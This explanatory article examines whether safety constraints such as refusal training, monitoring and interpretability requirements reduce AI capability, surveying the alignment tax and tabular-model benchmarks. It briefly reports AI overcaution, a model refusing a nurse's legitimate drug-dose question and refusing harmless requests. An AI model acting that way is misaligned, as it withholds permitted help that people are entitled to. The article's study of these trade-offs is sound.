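# Do safety constraints make AI systems less capable? The evidence from interpretability, refusal training and monitoring

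## What does it mean for a safety constraint to cost capability?

A capability tax is the ability an AI system loses because of a safety constraint, or the extra resources it needs to do the same things under that constraint. The constraint may be training that teaches a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, a filter placed in front of it, a rule that a person must approve its actions, or a requirement that people be able to understand how it works. When the constraint is training, researchers usually call this an "alignment tax" or a "safety tax". Anyone deciding how much safety to require needs to know how large these taxes are, but people often assume their size before anyone has measured it.

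### How developers build and constrain a language model

Most of the disputed cases concern language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. During training, a program runs the model on an enormous amount of text, measures its errors and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce those errors. The first and longest stage, pretraining, produces a model that holds a great deal of information but only continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions. The amount of calculation used to train or run a model is called compute.

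Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. The form that produced modern chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. People then compare several of the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Finally, the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

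A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request, and refusal training fine-tunes the model to decline harmful ones. A monitor is a separate program or person that watches what the model writes and does, and can raise an alarm or stop the model without changing the model itself.

Researchers test what a model can do by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics or programming, with an agreed way of marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage the model gets right.

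### The alignment tax

Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, at the EA Global conference in San Francisco. Christiano calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. A developer may have to choose between a system that does this robustly and one that is as competent as possible. The tax is the gap between the two, or "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system if the tax were zero, and the aligned system would be useless if the tax took away all its performance.

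Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer. Two years before the talk, Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* that aligning an advanced AI takes longer because it requires extra code and testing and rules out doing everything the fastest way. He proposed that a careful project would need at least 50% more time than one that cuts every corner, or two more years if that is less, even with the same ideas and similar computers. This figure could hardly have been measured, and he supported it only with analogies to space probes, rockets and secure operating systems.

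Christiano's talk offered two responses: governments and companies can become more willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it. In a comment under Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019), which presents the talk, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the tax in this scheme applies only to alignment, not to competence, the work of making a system good at its job. Later authors have used the word much more loosely.

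The size of the tax matters most when developers compete, because customers can switch to a rival model that lacks the constraint and does better at the tasks they care about. In their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF to follow instructions, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they wanted to avoid a tax because it encourages the use of models that are "unaligned but more capable". Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, wrote in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in such a market, since customers can switch between language models so easily. His example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and spread more widely. Leike acknowledges that this is only a correlation, as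 the products also differed in other ways.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends the reasoning to rivalry between states and argues that American and Chinese developers are already minimising the tax to move faster. Part of its evidence is that major laboratories shut down safety teams. This is suggestive at best, because a company can close a team for many reasons and the closure doesn't show how large the tax was.

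A much larger tax may be bearable where nobody is competing. Leike gives the example of AI systems that do alignment research. If the research needed for each new model would cost 1% of that model's development budget, a 1,000% tax on the systems doing the research would raise the cost to 11% of the budget, which a developer could still afford.

Leike's essay also divides the tax into three kinds. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with the system without the constraint. A development tax is the researchers' time, compute and payments for human feedback that the alignment work requires. Leike's "pretty rough" guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned enough to release. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3, and had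 fallen to about three by the time of the essay because the team could reuse data and code. Leike did not expect it to keep shrinking, because once models do work that people struggle to evaluate, the old training steps stop being enough and developers have to build new ones.

A developer can spend money and months on better training data, which may reduce the loss in performance from a safety constraint. A report of "no tax" based only on test scores may therefore leave out what the developer spent to reduce that loss.

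### What a claim about the tax has to name

Nobody can check the statement that safety training makes models less capable until it names the constraint, the baseline, the task and the unit.

The choice of baseline can determine whether safety training appears to reduce capability or increase it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the model's score on a general set of tests after safety training from the pretrained model's score. *SAVeR²* (2026) measures the drop from a reasoning model, which already writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Comparison with a pretrained model can make safety training look better in some respects, because pretrained models are so awkward to use. Leike reports that people testing the models preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the pretrained GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 was given worked examples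 in its prompt. By that comparison, training made the model much more useful. But the gain came from teaching the model to follow instructions, and Leike notes that the figure leaves out content restrictions. Measuring the effect of refusals on capability requires a baseline with the same instruction training and no refusal training.

The choice of task matters because a loss in one ability is weak evidence of a loss in another. *SAVeR²* defines its safety tax on reasoning alone, so a model that reasons as well as before has no safety tax, even if it now refuses many harmless questions. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses "safety cost" to mean how much less useful a model's replies to harmless requests become, and compares this loss across languages. A model may answer poorly in a language because of its safety training or because it was never good at that language. Separating the two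 requires a comparison with the same model's unconstrained answers in that language.

A description of a safety constraint should include how much safety it provides, because light refusal training that leaves a model easy to misuse will usually appear to reduce capability less than thorough training does. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) therefore defines the burden of alignment as the amount of a stated resource that a stated method needs to bring a model from a stated starting point to a stated safety target, such as a maximum rate of violations on a particular test. Much of the literature is less strict, so two papers that report a "tax" may have held quite different things fixed.

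### Four units for the same loss

The most common measure of lost capability is the number of points lost on a benchmark. This number is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because losing two points on a nearly solved test may be quite different from losing two points on a very difficult one.

A compute multiple, which is how many times as much computation a constrained system needs to match the baseline, avoids some of these problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares improvements measured on different tests by estimating how much additional training compute would have raised performance by the same amount. It calls this the compute-equivalent gain. Most of the techniques it surveys were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Losses can be converted the same way, and Canale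 allows the drop in performance from alignment to be expressed as the equivalent amount of training compute.

Leike prefers to measure the tax by compute at the time of use. If the aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model's single answer, the tax is 100%. Leike adds that four attempts on a tenth of all tasks make a 40% tax, but by the essay's own definition the extra compute is 30%, since the unaligned model also needs one attempt at each of those tasks. Compute at the time of use recurs with every question, while training compute is used once, so a report that gives a multiple should always specify which kind of compute it refers to.

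Suppose a model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly before safety training and 78% afterwards. With 1.5 times as much compute per question, enough to reason for longer or check its work, it gets back to 80%. The tax can be reported as 2 percentage points or as a compute multiple of 1.5, which is 50% in Leike's terms. Both figures are correct, so people can choose the one that makes the tax sound small or large. A company that spends $10 million a month running the model could spend $15 million to keep its accuracy, or keep its budget and accept 22 errors per hundred answers instead of 20.

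The amount of compute needed to recover lost benchmark points varies by model and test. If each doubling of compute adds one point, recovering two points takes four times the compute, compared with about 1.4 times if each doubling adds four points. A researcher needs the curve of score against compute for that model and test to convert lost points into a multiple of compute.

Some losses do not show up on either scale. If a model refuses to tell a nurse which dose of a drug is dangerous, more compute may not change the refusal, and a mathematics benchmark will not measure it. The natural measure of this loss is the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses. Losses from monitors and human approval are more naturally measured in delay or money, such as minutes of waiting per action, reviewers' wages, or the price of running a second model alongside the first.

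### Unavoidable, method-dependent and intended losses

Even a well-specified measurement of capability loss does not show whether the loss was unavoidable under any method, caused by the particular method the developers used, or something they intended.

Writers often confuse unavoidable costs with costs that depend on the training method. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax by saying that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". It then describes several methods that reduce the sacrifice and observes that a slight drawback remains. That drawback is evidence about the methods tried so far and doesn't show that every method must have one. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the forgetting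 that safety training causes by altering the training updates geometrically to preserve general abilities. A later paper on the theory of the tax reports that this method's losses were under 1% on most benchmarks and at most 2.67% on mathematics and coding. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing and safety, concludes that the evidence calls for measuring safety and usefulness together and does not support assuming an unavoidable loss.

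If one method reaches a given level of safety while lowering capability by two points, the unavoidable loss at that level is at most two points. No experiment with a single method can show that the loss is at least two points, because somebody may later find a better method, so a lower bound has to come from theory.

*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) assumes that a model stores safety and each of its abilities as directions in a space with many dimensions. It defines the tax rate for an ability as the squared cosine of the angle between its direction and the safety direction. The rate is zero when the directions are at right angles, so training can push the model towards safety without affecting the ability. At 60 degrees, the rate is a quarter. Young calls some of the overlap irreducible because safety and the ability are related in the data. The rest arises because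 the model has to pack many unrelated features into limited space, and it shrinks as the model gets larger, unless the number of abilities grows in step.

This suggests plotting the tax on each task against model size to see whether it keeps falling or levels off. Where it levels off, the conflict is built into the objectives. The theory also allows for a negative tax, where an improvement in ability makes the model safer. But the theory depends on the assumption about directions, and Young cautions that its agreement with earlier experiments is not evidence for it.

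Some loss of capability is intended. If a developer trains a model to stop giving instructions for making a nerve agent, the model will score lower on a chemistry benchmark that includes such questions, even though the training worked. This is why *Who Pays More for Safety?* considers only harmless requests. In practice, harmless and harmful requests are hard to separate. A question about weaknesses in a piece of software may come from its owner or from a thief, so people will disagree about whether some refusals are a drawback or a benefit of the constraint.

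### Interpretability as a precedent

Machine learning researchers have long argued over a similar claim, that a model whose reasoning people can follow must predict less accurately than a black-box model, whose workings they can't follow directly. In his talk, Christiano mentioned systems with understandable beliefs as one way to reduce the alignment tax. If such systems are easier to align, any accuracy lost by using them is part of that tax.

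The dispute is a useful precedent mainly because its best-studied cases are easy to test. On data in tables, such as medical or credit records, an interpretable model and a black-box model try to predict the same outcomes for the same people, so researchers can compare them on a single score. Many of these models also take little computation to train, so researchers can try many constrained models before blaming the constraint for a poor result, which hardly anyone can do with a large language model.

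The analogy has limits because the constraints act on different things. Interpretability restricts a model's form to certain kinds of rule or structure, but the goal is still to perform the full task as well as possible. Refusal training restricts behaviour. Developers want the model not to do some of what users ask, so they can't judge success by a simple accuracy score. Monitoring restricts the model's surroundings. A monitored model can score the same as before on every benchmark and still get less done in a day, because its actions have to wait for someone to approve them.

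## Are interpretable models less accurate on data in tables?

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* that accurate prediction generally requires more complex methods than the simple functions people can interpret. He had reason to think so, having just introduced the random forest, which averages the predictions of hundreds of simple models and usually predicts more accurately than any one of them.

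By 2016 the idea had appeared as a chart in a call for proposals from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, for its explainable AI programme. The chart ranked families of methods by accuracy and explainability, and showed the more accurate ones as harder to explain. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, reprinted it in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) and called it "fictional". The chart did not come from data, and its axes had no units. Rudin also doubted that a fair experiment could produce it, since the experiment might have to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018.

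Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her main claim covers structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables with columns for things like age or income. When such data is well prepared, she wrote, complex and simple models often show no significant difference in performance. Because she denies only that a conflict is necessary, her claim allows for a gap on particular datasets. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) criticises Rudin's argument, but it defines the trade-off as a claim about some real-world tasks, and its main examples are images, language and games. The two sides may therefore disagree less about tables than it seems. It is still unclear how often a gap appears on tables and how large it is.

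### From linear models to boosted trees

Suppose a lender has a table with one row per past borrower and columns for income, debt and missed payments, and wants to predict who will default. A linear model multiplies the value in each column by a weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression, the usual version for yes-or-no outcomes, then converts the total into a probability. Anyone can read the weights, but an extra $1,000 of debt always changes the total by the same amount, whether the borrower owes $2,000 or $200,000.

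A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the borrower has missed more than two payments, and makes a prediction at the end of each branch. The usual algorithms are greedy. They pick the question that helps most at each step and never go back to check whether a different opening question would have led to a better tree. Rudin writes that greedy methods might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. An optimised tree comes from a search over whole trees for the one with the lowest value of

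share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of conditions

where λ is the price of each condition. If λ is 0.01, an extra condition has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. The number of possible trees is enormous, but better algorithms and faster computers have made the search practical for many tables.

A generalised additive model also adds up one contribution per column, but it replaces each weight with a curve:

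score = b + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(missed payments)

The curve for debt can stay flat at first and then rise steeply. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line, so additive models can fit everything that linear models can and more. They still miss interactions, where the effect of one column depends on another, as when debt is dangerous only for borrowers with low incomes. Modellers can add terms for pairs of columns, such as f₁₂(income, debt), which a reader can inspect as a coloured grid. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), these pair terms make additive models substantially more accurate while keeping them interpretable, but additive models are easy to interpret only if they are simple enough. A model with 50 curves and a dozen grids takes effort to read.

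The explainable boosting machine is a widely used modern additive model. It builds each curve from many small decision trees that use one column at a time, then adds a limited number of terms for pairs of columns.

Boosted trees are among the standard black-box models for tables, and the popular versions are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Like the explainable boosting machine, they add up many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones, but each of their trees can combine several columns. The final prediction may therefore depend on interactions among many columns at once, which can't be plotted on a page. Boosted trees are a good baseline for the explainable boosting machine because the main difference between them is how many columns the model may combine. A gap in accuracy between the two roughly measures how much accuracy the model loses by limiting those combinations.

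### Credit scores and repeat offending

FICO, the credit-scoring company, ran a public challenge in 2018 using data on borrowers' credit histories. It asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and won the FICO Recognition Prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models and black boxes performed equally well on this data. In a 2026 keynote, which the analytics society INFORMS summarised in *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), she added that even scoring systems short enough to fit on one slide matched the black boxes. This is one dataset, and the account comes from a member of a winning team. But FICO chose the task, and its organisers evidently expected it to require a black box, so Rudin could not have picked it as an easy case.

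Her other well-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model from CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. CORELS produced three rules from data on Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The model predicts no arrest for everybody else. Rudin reports that the two models are correct at similar rates, both for people who are arrested again and for people who are not.

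The three rules' match with COMPAS is strong evidence about COMPAS but much weaker evidence about black boxes in general, because COMPAS, though secret, may not be especially complex. Experts designed it by hand from surveys, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Two earlier studies, one co-written by Rudin, are better evidence. She cites them as showing that standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predict recidivism about equally well, across many definitions of reoffending and many types of crime.

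Shorter models also require fewer entries, which leaves less room for typing errors, an advantage that benchmark scores don't measure. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

Rudin goes further and argues that interpretability can improve accuracy. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find faults in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models were simple ones that used a few meaningful columns. But nobody repeated the project with a black-box model and the same effort at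 cleaning the data, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from interpretability.

### Larger comparisons

Comparisons across many datasets are better evidence of what usually happens than a few successful projects. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After an extensive search for good settings, totaling 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability on tabular data.

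That conclusion can hold even if black boxes are more accurate on average, because a few additive models that match them are enough to refute a strict trade-off. One of the researchers, Mathias Kraus, also helped develop IGANN, an additive model built from neural networks that did well in the comparison. The result still deserves weight, but it should be checked against comparisons by people who have no model of their own to promote.

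One such comparison, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026), found a gap. The paper mainly tests methods for explaining black boxes, but it also reports how well different models predicted yes-or-no outcomes, measured by AUC (area under the curve). In the lending example, AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

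The four black boxes (a random forest, boosted trees, a neural network and a support vector machine) had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model made of smooth curves. Out of 1,000 such pairs of borrowers, the black boxes would put 917 in the right order and the additive model 900. The difference is 1.7 percentage points, but it means the additive model makes about 20% more ordering errors (100 instead of 83).

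The gap could be smaller, because the additive model had no pair terms and the paper describes a search for good settings only for the black boxes. It could be larger, because 0.917 is the average of four black boxes and a developer would use the best one. The 95% intervals around the two scores do not overlap, but they reflect only different random splits of the same datasets. Selbæk and Hammer note that results vary substantially more between datasets. They also chose tables with many continuous columns and excluded a credit dataset because most of its columns took only two values. A curve fits a two-valued column no better than a straight line does, so the results may not apply to tables of mostly yes-or-no answers.

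Selbæk and Hammer think their results count somewhat against Rudin's view. They propose keeping the accurate black box and explaining it with a method such as SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the individual columns. A new predictor made by adding up SHAP's contributions reached an AUC of 0.895, close to the additive model's 0.900. They argue that the explanation conveys nearly as much about the outcome as an interpretable model would, and the user keeps the better predictions. Rudin objects that all such explanations are approximations. Wherever the explanation and the black box disagree, the explanation is wrong about what the black box did, and users may have no way to tell when this happens.

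Black-box models have a clearer lead on broader benchmarks. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine as competitive with XGBoost and random forests, but the evidence comes from several popular datasets in the documentation of InterpretML, the software package that provides the model. *TabArena* (2025), a public leaderboard that covers 51 datasets, is a more demanding test.

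TabArena ranks methods with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on a newer black box, a method rated 400 points above another should win on about 91% of datasets, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. The leaderboard also reports "improvability", how much lower the best method's error is than the given method's, averaged over datasets. The table shows some of the 2025 results. "Tuned" means the researchers searched for good settings, and "combined" means they merged the predictions of several versions of the model.

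| Method | Type | Elo | Improvability | Training time per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, tuned and combined | Neural network | 1569 | 6.4% | 6,565 seconds |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | Boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% | 417 seconds |
| CatBoost, default settings | Boosted trees | 1432 | 9.0% | 7 seconds |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned and combined | Interpretable | 1292 | 14.4% | 1,332 seconds |
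| Explainable boosting machine, default settings | Interpretable | 1202 | 16.0% | 5 seconds |

With the same treatment, LightGBM's rating is 240 points above the explainable boosting machine's, so it should win on about 80% of datasets. Elo ratings count wins but ignore their size, so improvability is a useful addition. If the best method on a dataset has an error of 100, an improvability of 8.3% corresponds to an error of about 109 and one of 14.4% to about 117. Black boxes therefore win quite consistently, but usually by a moderate amount. However, the explainable boosting machine with default settings is rated about 200 points above the default random forest, the kind of black box that Breiman had in mind.

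No amount of computation that the researchers tried closed the gap. Tuning and combining explainable boosting machines took about 285 times as long as training one with its default settings, yet the result still ranked 140 points below CatBoost's defaults. The capability tax in these results is therefore hard to express as a compute multiple.

Stronger models have appeared since then, so the gap between the explainable boosting machine and the best black box has probably grown. In the November 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), a model called Kumo-Tabular came first among 99 methods and won about 95% of its comparisons with the others. Ratings from the two years are not directly comparable, though, because the set of methods has changed.

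### Weak baselines and unequal tuning

The performance gap between a black box and an interpretable model measures the effect of interpretability only if the interpretable model is a good one. In Selbæk and Hammer's results, the gap between the black boxes and a linear model, which had an AUC of 0.883, was 3.4 percentage points. The gap between the same black boxes and the additive model was half that.

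Older comparisons relied heavily on linear models and single trees, but even these often did well. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. People tend to quote this in favour of simple models, but it is also evidence of a drawback, because losing up to a tenth of the predictive power could matter a great deal in medicine or lending.

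Rudin's explanation is that researchers blamed the type of model for the failings of the algorithm. If a greedy algorithm produces a poor tree, researchers can't tell whether all small trees are poor or the algorithm missed a good one. They can tell with an optimised tree, because no other tree does better on the stated combination of training error and size.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* with 16 interpretable methods, nine for predicting quantities and seven for yes-or-no outcomes, on a total of 216 datasets. Optimised trees took about 100 times as long to train as greedy ones. They were much smaller and so easier to read, but slightly less accurate. At least in this study, then, greedy search did not limit the accuracy of trees. A time limit may have put the optimised trees at some disadvantage, and the researchers also capped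 the depth of the greedy trees to keep them readable.

Billa and colleagues call the extra training time an "interpretability tax". A hundredfold increase is a real drawback, but it sounds worse than it is, because they limited each final training run to 300 seconds and the extra time is needed only during training. Their study didn't include black boxes, so it can't show whether interpretable models are less accurate or by how much. It does show which interpretable models a fair comparison should include. The explainable boosting machine came first at predicting quantities and had a slight lead on yes-or-no outcomes.

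A model's settings can matter as much as the choice of model. The paper that introduced IGANN reported that IGANN could beat the explainable boosting machine, especially on small tables. Billa and colleagues often found the reverse and attribute the difference to the earlier paper's settings, which allowed the explainable boosting machine no pair terms. Anyone who compared that restricted version with a black box would have overstated how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model.

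TabArena gives an idea of how much unequal tuning can distort a comparison. The tuned and combined version of LightGBM is 240 points ahead of the tuned and combined version of the explainable boosting machine, but 330 points ahead of the explainable boosting machine with default settings. This difference in effort alone raises LightGBM's expected share of wins from 80% to 87%. A researcher who wants to promote an interpretable model can create the opposite bias by tuning it for weeks and running the black boxes with their defaults.

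Rudin acknowledges that building a good interpretable model can also require significant effort and knowledge of the subject, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to do it. This extra work is a development tax in Jan Leike's sense. Rudin considers it worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, where a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time.

### Measuring whether people understand the models

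All of these comparisons rest on the assumption that additive models, small trees and linear models are the interpretable ones. Researchers who study the trade-off directly need to measure both interpretability and accuracy, but some have assumed how interpretable a model is from its type.

Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, predicted daily bicycle traffic in four cities from the weather, public holidays and pandemic lockdowns. They ranked their models from most to least interpretable, first by type, following earlier literature, and then by number of parameters. Among the models usually considered interpretable, less interpretable ones tended to predict better, with a rank correlation of 0.36. R², a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.004 with each step down the ranking. Among black boxes the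 correlation was close to zero (−0.05), though it was 0.2 when the researchers counted only tuned models.

This is evidence that very simple models lose accuracy, at least on this one problem. It doesn't estimate the capability tax, which depends on how the best interpretable model compares with the best black box. Obster and colleagues deliberately included two versions of each type of model, one with few parameters and one with many. Small versions that predict badly can produce a correlation even if the best interpretable model is as good as any black box.

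Obster and colleagues argue that their ranking's association with predictive performance helps to validate it as a measure of interpretability. But if the ranking is judged partly by how well it tracks accuracy, its correlation with accuracy can't also be independent evidence of a trade-off.

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured people's understanding instead of assuming it. They used two public datasets. The first recorded the grades of Portuguese school students, and the task was to predict who would fail and might need tutoring. The second recorded house sales in King County, Washington, and the task was to predict which houses would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. They recruited 168 people who worked in education for the first dataset and 168 who worked in property for the second.

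Each participant used one black box and one interpretable model, in random order. The black box was a random forest, with or without SHAP explanations, and the interpretable model was a decision tree or a linear regression. Participants read a description of the model, including the overall importance of each column. They then saw the record of a student or house and predicted the model's output. In another task, they named the column that most influenced the model's output.

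On average, people did no better with the interpretable models than with the black boxes on either task, and they found the interpretable models more confusing. In the school study, participants were best at predicting the output of the black box that came with no SHAP explanation. Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information overwhelmed people. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the question at the top was the most important, even when it wasn't.

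The absence of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models are equally easy to understand, because each person did each task only once per model. Some participants also misread the question about the most important column, as the researchers acknowledge. And predicting a model's output is only one use of understanding it. An engineer looking for a mistake in the data, as in the New York project, needs to see how the model works, which the study did not test. Still, the results cast doubt on ranking models' interpretability by their type. OVGU's *Research paper published in IJIM*, a notice from the university in Magdeburg, summarises a separate user study that found three broad groups of algorithms where DARPA's chart suggests a smooth trade-off. The researchers concluded that people should stop ordering algorithms by their explainability.

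### What an average score can hide

Bell and colleagues' results on accuracy vary considerably with the score used. There was almost no trade-off in the share of correct predictions. On both the housing data and the school data, XGBoost was right 89% of the time and logistic regression 88%.

This score was bound to make the models look similar. A model that guessed "less than $645,000" for every house would have been right 75% of the time, which left only 25 percentage points in which better models could differ. In the school data, the columns for absences and past failures included information from the year the models were predicting. This made the task easier for every model and may have narrowed the gap between them.

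The assessors in the housing example could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they cared about what share of the top-ranked quarter was really expensive. Bell and colleagues call this share precision at 25%. XGBoost, the black-box model, scored 85%, and the best interpretable model, a decision tree, scored 78%. XGBoost would therefore find about seven more of the expensive houses for every hundred inspected. On the school data, XGBoost and logistic regression both scored 77%.

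Only XGBoost had the seven-point lead on the housing data. The random forest, which was the black box that participants used, scored 78%, the same as the decision tree. Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes may often be both the most accurate models and the easiest for users to understand, but on the housing data they did not measure how well people understand XGBoost. They also did not test additive models with curves or pair terms, which might have narrowed the gap.

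Averages over datasets can mislead, just as averages over houses can. RealMLP had the highest rating on the 2025 TabArena leaderboard because it did consistently well, but it came first outright on only one dataset, as did the tuned and combined explainable boosting machine. Someone with a single table to model doesn't need a method that does well on 51 others, and on some tables an interpretable model will match or beat the best black box. Rudin argues that this happens so often because many different models can fit the same data almost equally well.

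Billa and colleagues tried to predict how interpretable methods would compare with each other from properties of the dataset, such as its size, its number of columns and how much the classes overlap. This worked fairly well for models that predict quantities but mostly failed for models that predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as loan defaults and arrests. They did not try to predict the gap between interpretable models and black boxes, but that is unlikely to be easier. An organisation that wants to know how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model on its own data has to train both kinds of model and compare them.

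Rudin has proposed that organisations introducing a black box for high-stakes decisions be required to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A stronger version would forbid the black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Either rule would depend on how hard the organisation tried to build a good interpretable model, and a company that sells a black box has little reason to tune the alternative well. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to keep such companies careful. That risk seems more likely to work if outsiders can get the data and run the comparison themselves.

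## Why can a constraint cost nothing, and when must it cost something?

A rule that models must be interpretable excludes some of the models a developer could otherwise have used. Call the full class of models H and the interpretable ones H_I. Then

lowest error in H ≤ lowest error in H_I

because the best model in H_I also belongs to H. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, build their analysis on this inequality. They do not define interpretability. They assume only that someone has decided which models count as interpretable without looking at the training data. The inequality therefore holds for any rule that excludes models, including a safety rule.

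The inequality compares the best models that exist, but a developer has to use whichever model training finds. It therefore doesn't imply that a constraint can never help, or that it will usually do some harm.

### Two sources of error

Training chooses a model by its errors on a limited number of examples, and some models do well on those examples by luck. The chosen model's error on new cases therefore has two parts:

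error of the trained model = lowest error in the class + error added by failing to find the best model

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the allowed class, and estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model using limited examples. A constraint can't lower approximation error, but it can lower estimation error because a smaller class contains fewer models that could fit the examples by luck. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between interpretability and accuracy is possible, depending on which error changes more.

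A standard result for classes with a finite number of models shows how the amount of data affects this balance. If the class contains |H| models and the developer has n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model's error rate on the examples is within

√((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

of its true error rate. The trained model may be worse than it looks by this amount, and the best model may look worse than it is by the same amount. The estimation error is therefore at most twice the value of the formula.

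Suppose δ is 0.05, the small class has 2²⁰ models (about a million) and the large class has 2²⁰⁰. With 2,000 examples, the formula gives about 0.066 for the small class and 0.189 for the large one. With 2,000,000 examples, it gives about 0.002 and 0.006. Suppose also the best model in the large class is wrong 20% of the time and the best in the small class is wrong 21% of the time, so the constraint raises the lowest possible error by one percentage point.

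| Training examples | Class | Lowest error in the class | Limit on estimation error | Limit on total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Small | 21% | 13.2 points | 34.2% |
| 2,000 | Large | 20% | 37.7 points | 57.7% |
| 2,000,000 | Small | 21% | 0.4 points | 21.4% |
| 2,000,000 | Large | 20% | 1.2 points | 21.2% |

With 2,000 examples, the small class has the better guarantee by more than 23 points. The large class overtakes it at roughly 1.2 million examples and is ahead by about 0.2 points at 2 million. With unlimited data, the estimation errors disappear and the one-point loss remains.

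These figures are upper limits and do not predict the errors of real models. A limit of 57.7% is higher than the 50% error rate expected from tossing a coin, and good algorithms often perform much better with a large class than the formula guarantees. The example shows that the sign of the expected tax can change with the amount of data, but a developer can't use it to find where the change happens.

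Dziugaite and colleagues note, however, that when the best model in a class makes almost no errors, the limit on estimation error can shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. A hundred times as much data then reduces the limit by a factor of 100 instead of 10. If only the large class contains such a model, the large class's estimation error may shrink faster than the small class's, even though training has more models to choose from. A constraint is therefore less likely to improve accuracy on tasks that an unconstrained model can do almost perfectly.

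### Many models that are nearly as good as the best

So far, the constraint has had to make up for a one-point loss, but Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues argue that on many problems there is hardly any loss. They build on Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime.

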